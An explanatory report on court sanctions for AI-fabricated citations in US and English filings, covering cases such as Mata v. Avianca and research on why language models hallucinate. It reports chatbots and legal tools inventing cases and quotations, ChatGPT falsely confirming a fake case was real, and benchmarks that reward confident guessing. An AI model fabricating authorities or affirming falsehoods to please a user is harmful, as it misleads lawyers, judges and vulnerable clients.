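# Court sanctions for AI-fabricated citations in legal filings

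## False citations and why courts punish them

Since 2023, lawyers, including prosecutors, and people representing themselves have filed court papers citing cases that AI tools invented, without looking the cases up. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales respond with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case, such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's legal fees.

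By early April 2026, penalties were getting heavier and cases more frequent. Kaste (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that a federal court had ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. The best-known fines, $3,000 for each of the lawyers who represented MyPillow's chief executive, seemed to have discouraged few others. A week earlier, a Georgia prosecutor had admitted that AI software supplied unchecked citations for her briefs, as the state's highest court recounts in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal noted a "considerable increase" in fictitious cases during the second half of 2025 in its immigration ruling *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026).

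The Georgia court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it in May. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers in November. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relayed that count in late November.

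### Authorities and citations

An authority is a decided case, statute or rule that a party relies on to show what the law is. Decided cases carry weight in the United States and in England and Wales because both have common-law systems, where judges' past decisions are a source of law. A higher court's ruling generally binds the courts below it, and rulings from other courts may still be persuasive. So a lawyer who wants to argue that the deadline for filing a lawsuit stops running while the defendant is bankrupt looks for a case in which a court held exactly that, and cites it.

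A citation tells the reader where to find a decision. The American citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" should lead to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, starting on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. English courts number their own judgments, so "[2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin)" means judgment 2435 of 2020 from the Administrative Court of the High Court of England and Wales. Each citation points to only one place, which makes a wrong one easy to expose. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel looked up the American citation above in 2023 and found an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

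Courts work on the assumption that judges will not have to treat every citation as a possible fake, although judges can look up any case and usually want to when it is new to them. Each side presents the authorities that help it, the judge weighs them, and the lawyers owe the court a duty of honesty that ranks above loyalty to the client. Solicitors in England and Wales must also tell the court about relevant cases likely to affect the outcome, including those that help the other side. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, the leading English judgment on AI and false citations, Sharp (2025) adopted a fellow judge's view that courts must be able "to rely without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry into law and fact.

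### Three kinds of false citation

The simplest false citation is to a case that does not exist. In the housing dispute behind the Ayinde judgment, a barrister cited *R (El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) as a ruling on a council's duty to house homeless people. No such case exists, and Sharp pointed out that the citation number belongs to a judgment about a charity's liability for business rates.

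An invented quotation attributes words to a real decision that does not contain them. One of the documents in the Mata case attributed a passage on the purpose of an air-travel treaty to the US Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, but the passage does not appear in that decision.

A false citation can also name a real case but misstate what was decided. In 2025, an English immigration judge read written arguments that cited *Dzineku-Liggison* as holding that a government policy on fee waivers was unlawful because it restricted access too much. The judge had decided that case himself and had made no such ruling. The citation also named the wrong court.

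One document can contain all of these errors. In a claim against a Qatari bank that Sharp considered alongside Ayinde's, a court assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 led to no case. Many of the rest were real cases with invented quotations, or had nothing to do with the dispute. The boundaries between these categories are also unsettled. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that a taxonomy "continues to evade us", and describes a plan by the legal database Lexis to distinguish a fictional citation from a fictional case name attached to another case's real citation. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, also counts citations to overruled cases among the hallmarks of AI output, although lawyers cited overruled cases long before chatbots existed.

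A search for the name and number exposes a fabricated case in about a minute, whereas somebody has to read a real decision to discover that it does not support the argument. Misreading a case is also an ordinary mistake, and under American precedent a merely incorrect statement of law does not breach Rule 11. A lawyer who cites a fabricated case has far less room for that excuse, because there was no decision to misread.

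### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first prominent case began as a small injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. Mata's side needed legal authority to show that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

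Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". The cases it gave him were hallucinations, meaning false content that an AI model presents as fact. Schwartz could not appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1. LoDuca had checked it for style but had read none of the cases.

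Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca and Schwartz should have withdrawn the filing then, but neither did. LoDuca passed the airline's brief unread to Schwartz, who read it and later testified that he assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to access. Castel then searched for the cases himself, also without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca obtained an extra week by telling the court that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one away.

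On April 25 they filed what they presented as copies or excerpts of eight decisions. ChatGPT had made up six of them, including one that cites itself as precedent. The most notorious, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a wrongful-death claim over George Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". *Varghese* also cites a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, for a point about bankruptcy, but *Rimstat* is about sanctioning lawyers for misconduct and does not discuss that point.

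Schwartz admitted where the cases came from only on May 25, three weeks after Castel had issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why they should not be sanctioned. Even then, he claimed to have used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing in June, he conceded that his only other research had been a failed attempt to use the firm's database.

This conduct led Castel to sanction the lawyers. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, precedent in that part of the federal system required him to find bad faith before imposing them, and he accepted that poor and sloppy research alone would not have met that standard. He found bad faith in what the lawyers had done while partly aware that something was wrong. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, could not find it, and kept quiet. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, had sworn to a second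 document with no basis, and had lied about the vacation. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000, for which the two lawyers and their firm were all liable. (The appendix to the Ayinde judgment wrongly gives it as $5,000 each.) He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He did not order an apology, because a compelled apology is not a sincere one. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the offender and others in the same position, and Castel thought $5,000 was enough, given the publicity, the lawyers' remorse and their clean disciplinary records. Whether it was enough to deter others is harder to say. Rodriguez calls *Mata* an early warning.

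### The harms that courts name

Castel opened his order with a list of harms that judges in both countries have drawn on since. The first is wasted effort. Avianca's lawyers had to search for decisions that did not exist, and because they never asked for their fees, the $5,000 went to the court rather than to them. Opponents in other cases have recovered money. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

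False citations take up judges' time, which nobody reimburses. Castel's 34-page sanctions order decides nothing about Mata's injury. The Upper Tribunal explained that its judges specialise in immigration law, so they notice an unfamiliar case and look for it before they decide. A fabricated case sends them on what the tribunal called a "fool's errand", which takes time away from other people's cases. In one of the two matters before the tribunal, a judge had searched for four authorities and found none of them as cited. He issued two orders demanding explanations and then sat with two colleagues to question the solicitor.

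People who file false citations often argue that they did little harm, because the legal point was sound and a real case would have supported it. The barrister in Ayinde's case compared her citations to a tin with the wrong label and the right contents. The Upper Tribunal answered that "the label on the tin is obviously important", because the judge uses the citation to search for the case. Without a real case to read, the judge also cannot check whether the point is sound, and has only the word of the person who supplied the fake. The legal point in Ayinde's case was also wrong, because the filing said that councils must house people who are awaiting a review, while the statute says that they may.

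Clients can lose more than anyone. Fabricated cases take up space in a brief that real arguments might have filled, and the court may never hear of genuine precedents that would have helped. Sometimes the whole case is lost. The New York judge who made the $39,000 order had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, Law360 reported, and a Missouri appeals court dismissed an appeal because the litigant's brief contained multiple fabricated citations. The Upper Tribunal was especially concerned about immigration clients, who are often vulnerable and struggle to pay the larger costs bills that result when an opponent has to trace false citations.

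The most serious risk is that false law ends up in a judgment. This has already happened in Georgia, where a trial judge denied a new trial to a woman convicted of murder. The order, which was largely the prosecutor's draft, cited nonexistent cases, and the Georgia Supreme Court vacated it. Fabricated cases can also spread by accident. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fakes as authorities in the first version of their brief, then caught the mistake. When Castel attached *Varghese* to his order as an example, marked as not for citation, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text and linked it to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image, according to UNC Law Library. *Varghese* seems not to have spread much further. By June 2026 only one other court had cited it, while disciplining a lawyer.

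Castel also worried about harm to the reputations of judges whose names appear on rulings they never wrote, and to the reputation of the legal system generally. This harm is harder to measure than hours or fees. He also feared that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Sharp summarises an English tax tribunal case from later in 2023 in which something similar happened. A taxpayer named Harber had relied on nine fabricated decisions. When the tribunal told her that it could not find them, she asked how it could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. It could be confident because the tax authority had supplied each judgment in full and anyone could read them on public websites, which Harber had not known existed.

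## How AI tools produce false citations and why lawyers miss them

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model writes its answer one short piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. Citations are easy to imitate this way because their format hardly varies. If a lawyer asks for an appeals case in which a bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing an airline, the citation will likely start with a passenger's surname, followed by "v.", the name of an airline, a volume number, "F.3d", a page number, and a court and year in brackets. Each part fits the parts before it, but unless the chatbot also searches a database, nothing in the process checks whether that volume has such a case on that page.

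Fabricated citations often contain real details. In *Twist It Up, Inc. v. Annie International, Inc.* (2025), Judge Dolly Gee of the Central District of California suspected AI use in a filing that cited two cases she could not find. The database number given for *James v. Claussen* belongs to a brief in a Texas manslaughter case. *Lewis v. CCPOA* looked like a garbled version of a real decision on the same procedural question, with the wrong number, court and date. UNC Law Library also points to a real 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, whose name resembles that of the fake *Varghese* case in *Mata v. Avianca*. The two are unrelated, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

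### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often give an answer when they could say they know of no such case. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible but wrong.

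Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the patterns of its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if every training document is true. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and use the model itself as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

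error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, while the model generates any falsehood it classifies as true with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and standard pretraining tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will also generate false ones.

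Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays. A person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else about the person reveals the right one. They find that a freshly pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appears only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, at least 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. A case's volume and page number are arbitrary in much the same way. The citation of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's school segregation ruling, appears online thousands of times, while a trial judge's ruling on a filing deadline may appear once or never.

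*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues disagree with the usual conclusion that hallucination is therefore inevitable, because a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The practical question is why developers, who train models further after pretraining, have not taught them to say "I don't know" more often.

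Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, for rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so even an unlikely guess raises its average score. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. The team proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer, so guessing would raise its average score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right.

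Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This training further encourages confident answers, even though models carry some usable signal of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Researchers have begun to test whether models fail to say "I don't know" on legal questions. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) includes trap questions about data protection law to which the only right answer is that no such provision exists.

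### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Companies that sell legal research tools responded with retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first searches a database for documents that match the question, then passes them to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*. A model on its own may give a realistic but wrong year for an obscure ruling, whereas a retrieval tool can look up the case and supply the right one.

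The search can still find the wrong case. Many systems choose documents by how closely their wording matches the question, but in law a close match may come from another state or from before a change in the law. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real but unpublished and rarely cited order by another judge, probably because the order used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was called William Luther.

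Even after a successful search, the model can misdescribe the retrieved material. In another test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a legal standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The decision it cited was real and still good law, but only described the older, overruled decision. A tool on Westlaw attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The model may also misquote a source, because it generates the words inside quotation marks the same way it generates all other text.

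A link to a real case can make it harder to notice that the case doesn't support the claim. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrowest sense, that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls the invented case "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It argues that testers should check whether the cited authority supports the particular claim, in the court and at the date in question.

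### How often the tools get it wrong

Early general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries on average, according to a 2024 study by Dahl and others, cited by Magesh and colleagues. Those models are now outdated, and the study did not cover tools that draw on a legal database.

Magesh and colleagues tested three of those tools in spring 2024. They took 40 questions unchanged from existing sets and wrote or adapted another 162. They registered all the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree or the law has changed, simple facts about cases, and questions built on a false premise. The researchers read every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The commercial tools hallucinated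 between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4 did without a database. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two legal tools. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

These figures are old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, although UNC Law Library was still quoting the 17% to 33% range in June 2026. The figures also describe whole answers to research questions, many of them deliberately awkward, so they do not mean that 17% to 33% of the citations in a brief will be fake.

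*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT produces false case citations. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting requests, modelled on real filings that had got people into trouble, to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time. They checked the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as false if its number led to no case or to a case with a different name. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations would contain about one false citation on average.

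The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its cause is unclear. Newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and the cases are less famous. However, obscurity alone cannot explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and included the most accurate model tested. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, dates from late 2025, so the figure may be too high or too low for chatbots in use in December 2026. The rise is still evidence against the common expectation that each new model will make fewer such errors than the last.

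*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how complete the reference database is, since a real case missing from it looks like a fake. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Westlaw as well as a free source. Their count leaves out real cases cited for an argument they do not support, so the total share of false citations must be higher. Researchers are only starting to measure that kind of error. *When Citations Mislead?* (October 2026) introduces a test of whether software can spot claims that the cited appeals decisions do not support.

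### Products sold to lawyers

In cases where the AI tool is known, most lawyers had used an ordinary chatbot. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. The tool is known in only 34 of them. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Lexis's in three, and CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, in one. These numbers depend on how many lawyers use each product and admit it, so they cannot show which product is safest.

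*Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), in the Central District of California, is an early example involving a specialist tool. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld required anyone who drafted a filing with AI to disclose it. He noticed apparent errors in a brief with no such disclosure and asked whether AI had been used. The plaintiff's lawyer replied that an AI tool had helped to find authorities and organise the arguments at an early stage. Blumenfeld searched several times for one of the cases, *Shell Petroleum N.V. v. Republic of Costa Rica*, but could not find it, and two real cases seemed to have little to do with the points they were cited for. The lawyer then named the tool as Lexis+ AI. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, reports that the plaintiff's lawyer stressed that LexisNexis had marketed the tool as providing "hallucination-free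 legal citations". He still had to pay $3,500, as Gee noted in *Twist It Up*.

Lawyers' accounts of which product failed are not always reliable. A Louisiana lawyer told a federal court that her false authorities came from Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research tool, an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The judge's demand for the research history revealed that a suspended lawyer had done the research and that she had only assumed he used Westlaw. Belanger (2025) reported in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, on the technology site Ars Technica, that she eventually agreed Westlaw had not produced the fakes.

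The evidence is stronger in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), because the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", included the product's name. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, was representing a drug defendant at public expense. The judges found three quotations in the brief that did not appear in the cited sources or anywhere else they looked. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It quoted the court in *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the court had ruled for him on how to count the participants in the crime.

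Every authority in question was real. This is what one would expect from a tool that searches a genuine database and then writes about what it finds. The Sixth Circuit cited Magesh and colleagues when it warned lawyers about products from trusted suppliers. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought it, had advertised that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* still presents CoCounsel as the professional alternative to chatbots that invent cases. CoCounsel may well invent fewer cases, but that would not have protected Howe. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, took him off the case and referred him for possible discipline.

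### How the errors got past lawyers

A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to get a first draft, and Howe then spent six hours adding to it. He admitted that he had not adequately checked what the tool had written. Many lawyers have given courts similar accounts. 404 Media gathered such explanations from the records of dozens of cases, and Belanger reviewed 23 cases in which courts had imposed sanctions. Lawyers facing a penalty have reason to present themselves well, and some of their explanations proved unreliable. One New York lawyer blamed malware for inserting fake cases into his filing, then abandoned the claim after the court's lunch break.

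Lawyers often blame a lack of time, and the explanation is often believable. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief had a paralegal draft it and did not review the draft carefully. An Alabama lawyer was at a hospital with a relative when a court moved up a conference in his client's case. He had free access to a conventional research service, but it required a separate browser window and he found switching programs on his laptop's touchpad tedious. He instead used Ghostwriter Legal, an AI add-on that was already open beside his document. In May 2026 a lawyer for a former Homeland Security official told a California judge that he had drafted a motion with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because of "tight time constraints". The motion contained invented quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

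AI speeds up drafting but not checking, which takes longer if the draft cites more cases. A lawyer who turns to AI because of a deadline is therefore likely to be short of time to check the draft too. This situation is now common. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms were using generative AI at work.

Some lawyers did check their citations, but by asking a chatbot. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that it was. Such an answer is almost no evidence that the case exists, because the model generates it the same way it generated the citation, and "yes" is a likely continuation of a conversation that has treated the case as real. Training on human ratings may make this worse, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Specialist tools have the same weakness. Magesh and colleagues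 gave Ask Practical Law AI a question with a false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. The tool didn't correct the mistake and added more false information about the case.

Using a different model to check for errors is better, but still risky. A California lawyer had ChatGPT "enhance" his appeal briefs and ran the results through other AI platforms to check them. He never read the enhanced versions. Nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the court fined him $10,000 in September 2025.

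Liu and colleagues tested how many errors an AI checker can catch under good conditions. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, added some AI-written summaries of cases, and gave several models search tools to find the errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with the tools and 58.2% without them. But only about 41% of the passages it flagged were among the known errors, so a lawyer using it would spend much of their time on false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, was right about 76% of the time when it flagged something, but it found only 63% of the errors. Most of the models caught more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. No model reliably caught wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

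Using AI to polish a finished draft is a less obvious danger. A model asked to improve a passage rewrites it and can add new authorities. A lawyer who checked every citation beforehand may see no reason to check again. An Oklahoma lawyer told a court that he had asked ChatGPT only to make his writing more persuasive and had not expected it to add citations. A Washington lawyer had taken material from Lexis's AI assistant without checking it, then put the brief through two editing programs, Grammarly and ProWritingAid. He said he did not know that quotations had been added, and spent a day with technical staff trying to find out how. It is hard to say which of the three AI products produced them.

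Lawyers who file fabricated citations most often say that someone else was responsible. 404 Media found that they most often blamed their assistants, while Belanger found that they most often claimed not to know that AI had been used. In a Utah appeal, an unlicensed law clerk took a fabricated case from ChatGPT, and neither lawyer responsible for the petition reviewed it before it was filed. A Hawaii lawyer hired another lawyer by the day to write a brief and did not check the citations. In Florida, a lawyer who had never used AI for legal work before put an invented case into a draft, and the local lawyer on the case signed it without checking. Charlotin's database records fines of $1,000 for the lawyer who added the case and $500 for the local lawyer.

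Citations can get less checking when several people work on a case, because each may assume that another has done it. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues, including lawyers at the much larger firm K&L Gates, without telling them that it came from AI or that he had not verified the citations. The outline contained invented citations, and many ended up in the brief that the two firms submitted, as LawNext's *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025) describes. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a judge found eight faulty citations in a motion that both of a company's lawyers had signed.

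One lawyer who had not looked up her own citations told the judge that typing a citation into Westlaw or Lexis takes 7.6 seconds. She was arguing that she should not have to pay her opponents for hours of work on her fake citations. Howe would have needed more time to check his, because *Washington* and *Anthony* are real cases and he would have had to read them.

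## How US courts find false citations and what powers they have

If a lawyer files a false citation without checking it, the next person likely to check it is the opponent, who has to answer the argument. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, Derence Fivehouse, representing himself, sued the Defense Department over a change to the medicines its health programme covers. When a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, filed a brief opposing one of his requests, Fivehouse replied that it contained fabricated quotations and misstated what cases had decided. The judge checked the brief and agreed with him. The brief cited pages 295 and 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

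Judges find many false citations themselves. Rodriguez notes that federal courts have generally started sanctions proceedings over AI errors without waiting for a party to ask. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements that her court, the Fifth Circuit, had found in a single reply brief. A reply brief is normally the last brief in an appeal, so the opponent has no chance to point out its errors in writing. A judge who cannot find a case can check with the court that supposedly decided it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel confirmed with the Eleventh Circuit's clerk that *Varghese* was not one of its rulings.

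### From the order to the ruling

A court must tell a lawyer what they may have done wrong and let them respond before it imposes a sanction. The judge in *Fivehouse* first ordered Renfer to answer the allegations. Renfer wrote that the error was "clerical" and that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He did not mention AI. The judge then issued an order to show cause and called Renfer and his office to a hearing on March 10, 2026, where Renfer read out an apology that again did not mention AI. When the judge then asked him about the false passages one by one, he testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, "panicked", and used AI to catch up. News outlets reported that the Justice Department fired him the next day. In May the judge ruled that he had knowingly filed a brief containing fabricated quotations. The judge wrote that such conduct would ordinarily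 justify serious sanctions, but that a public reprimand was enough because Renfer had already suffered professionally.

A lawyer who is not frank about false citations can receive a heavier sanction. Heather Hersh, who signed the reply brief in *Fletcher*, first told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and sent more questions. They also read summaries of her cases on three free legal websites and found none of the false quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe that either. They fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that a franker response would probably have earned a lighter sanction.

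Other lawyers dispute the court's order to explain their citations. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit ordered two Tennessee lawyers to explain more than two dozen false citations. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) lists their objections, including claims that the order was void and that legal privilege protected them. The court sanctioned both lawyers.

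The Seventh Circuit was more lenient in *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 ruling published on FindLaw. At oral argument, the judges asked an immigration lawyer about two cases and a quotation in her brief that did not exist, and she could not explain them. She later wrote that she had presumably copied the passage from an older brief and was "way too technologically challenged" to have used AI. The judges found her explanation plausible because the errors were few and mostly supported a point that nobody disputed. They admonished her publicly without issuing an order to show cause.

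### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 covers civil cases in the federal district courts, which are the trial courts. A lawyer, or a litigant without one, must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. By presenting the paper to the court, that person certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. Castel held in *Mata* that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule does not cover oral statements or the documents that parties exchange during discovery, when each side gathers evidence from the other.

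The test of a reasonable inquiry is objective, so a lawyer's sincerity is no defence. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024) quotes a judge's remark that a court may punish a lawyer with "an empty head but a pure heart". The original Rule 11, from 1938, allowed sanctions only for bad faith, and for more than forty years courts rarely sanctioned anyone under it. An amendment in 1983 introduced the objective test and required judges to sanction every violation. Critics complained that this discouraged lawyers from making new arguments, and in 1993 another amendment made sanctions optional again.

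How much research is reasonable depends on the time available, the difficulty of the law and the importance of the point. Gunder, who teaches law at the University of Idaho, found many cases in which judges excused poor research. The Seventh Circuit once said that a reasonable inquiry "does not turn up every dusty statute and precedent". But that leniency applies to authorities a lawyer failed to find, and it is much harder to excuse a lawyer for not reading a case they chose to cite.

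The inquiry may also extend to other people's work. After a Stanford professor admitted that an expert declaration he had drafted with AI contained fake citations, a federal court suggested that lawyers may have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. The N.D. Tex. Blog objected that lawyers should be able to rely on a witness's sworn statement because lying in one is a crime.

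### A party's motion or the court's own initiative

A party that wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days. If the other side withdraws or corrects the paper within this period, known as the safe harbour, the party cannot file the motion. Otherwise, the party can file it, and the judge applies the objective test. A judge who finds a violation can order the offender to pay the legal fees it caused, and sometimes the cost of the motion.

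A court that acts on its own initiative issues an order to show cause. The lawyer has no safe harbour, so withdrawing the brief does not remove the risk of a sanction. Any fine goes to the court. Rodriguez reads the 1993 amendment as allowing fee awards only on a party's motion, although Gunder cites a decision that makes an exception for bad faith. An opponent who has spent days tracing fake cases may therefore get nothing under Rule 11 if the judge acts first.

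Whichever way the case begins, the sanction must be no heavier than deterrence requires, the limit Castel applied in *Mata*. The advisory committee that drafted the 1993 amendment suggested that judges consider whether the violation was deliberate or part of a pattern, whether the person had legal training, and what they could afford. The sanction need not involve money. In 2002 a New Jersey federal judge ordered a lawyer to write at least 20 pages on Rule 11, with no help from an assistant. Judges can also dismiss a claim but rarely do, because dismissal punishes the client.

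### Whether the court must find bad faith

Rule 11 does not set a separate standard for cases that a judge starts. The argument over bad faith comes from a 1993 advisory committee comment that courts would ordinarily issue orders to show cause only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". The federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, have interpreted this comment differently.

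The Second Circuit, which includes New York, sets the strictest standard for sanctions that a judge raises unprompted. In *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), a law firm had let its client submit a false affidavit in a trademark case. The majority held that a judge must find subjective bad faith before imposing such sanctions, because the lawyer has no safe harbour in which to correct the mistake, and because fear of a sanction might stop lawyers from filing papers that would help their clients. The court has since limited this requirement to cases where the lawyer had no opportunity to withdraw or correct the filing.

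Judge Underhill argued in dissent that the committee was predicting how judges would use the power rather than restricting it, and that no one had restored the bad-faith test since the 1983 amendment abolished it. The First Circuit agreed in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), finding nothing in the rule's wording that requires more than a breach of the ordinary duty. The Fifth Circuit applied an objective standard in *Jenkins v. Methodist Hospitals of Dallas* (2007), and the Third Circuit rejected a bad-faith requirement in *Wharton* (2024).

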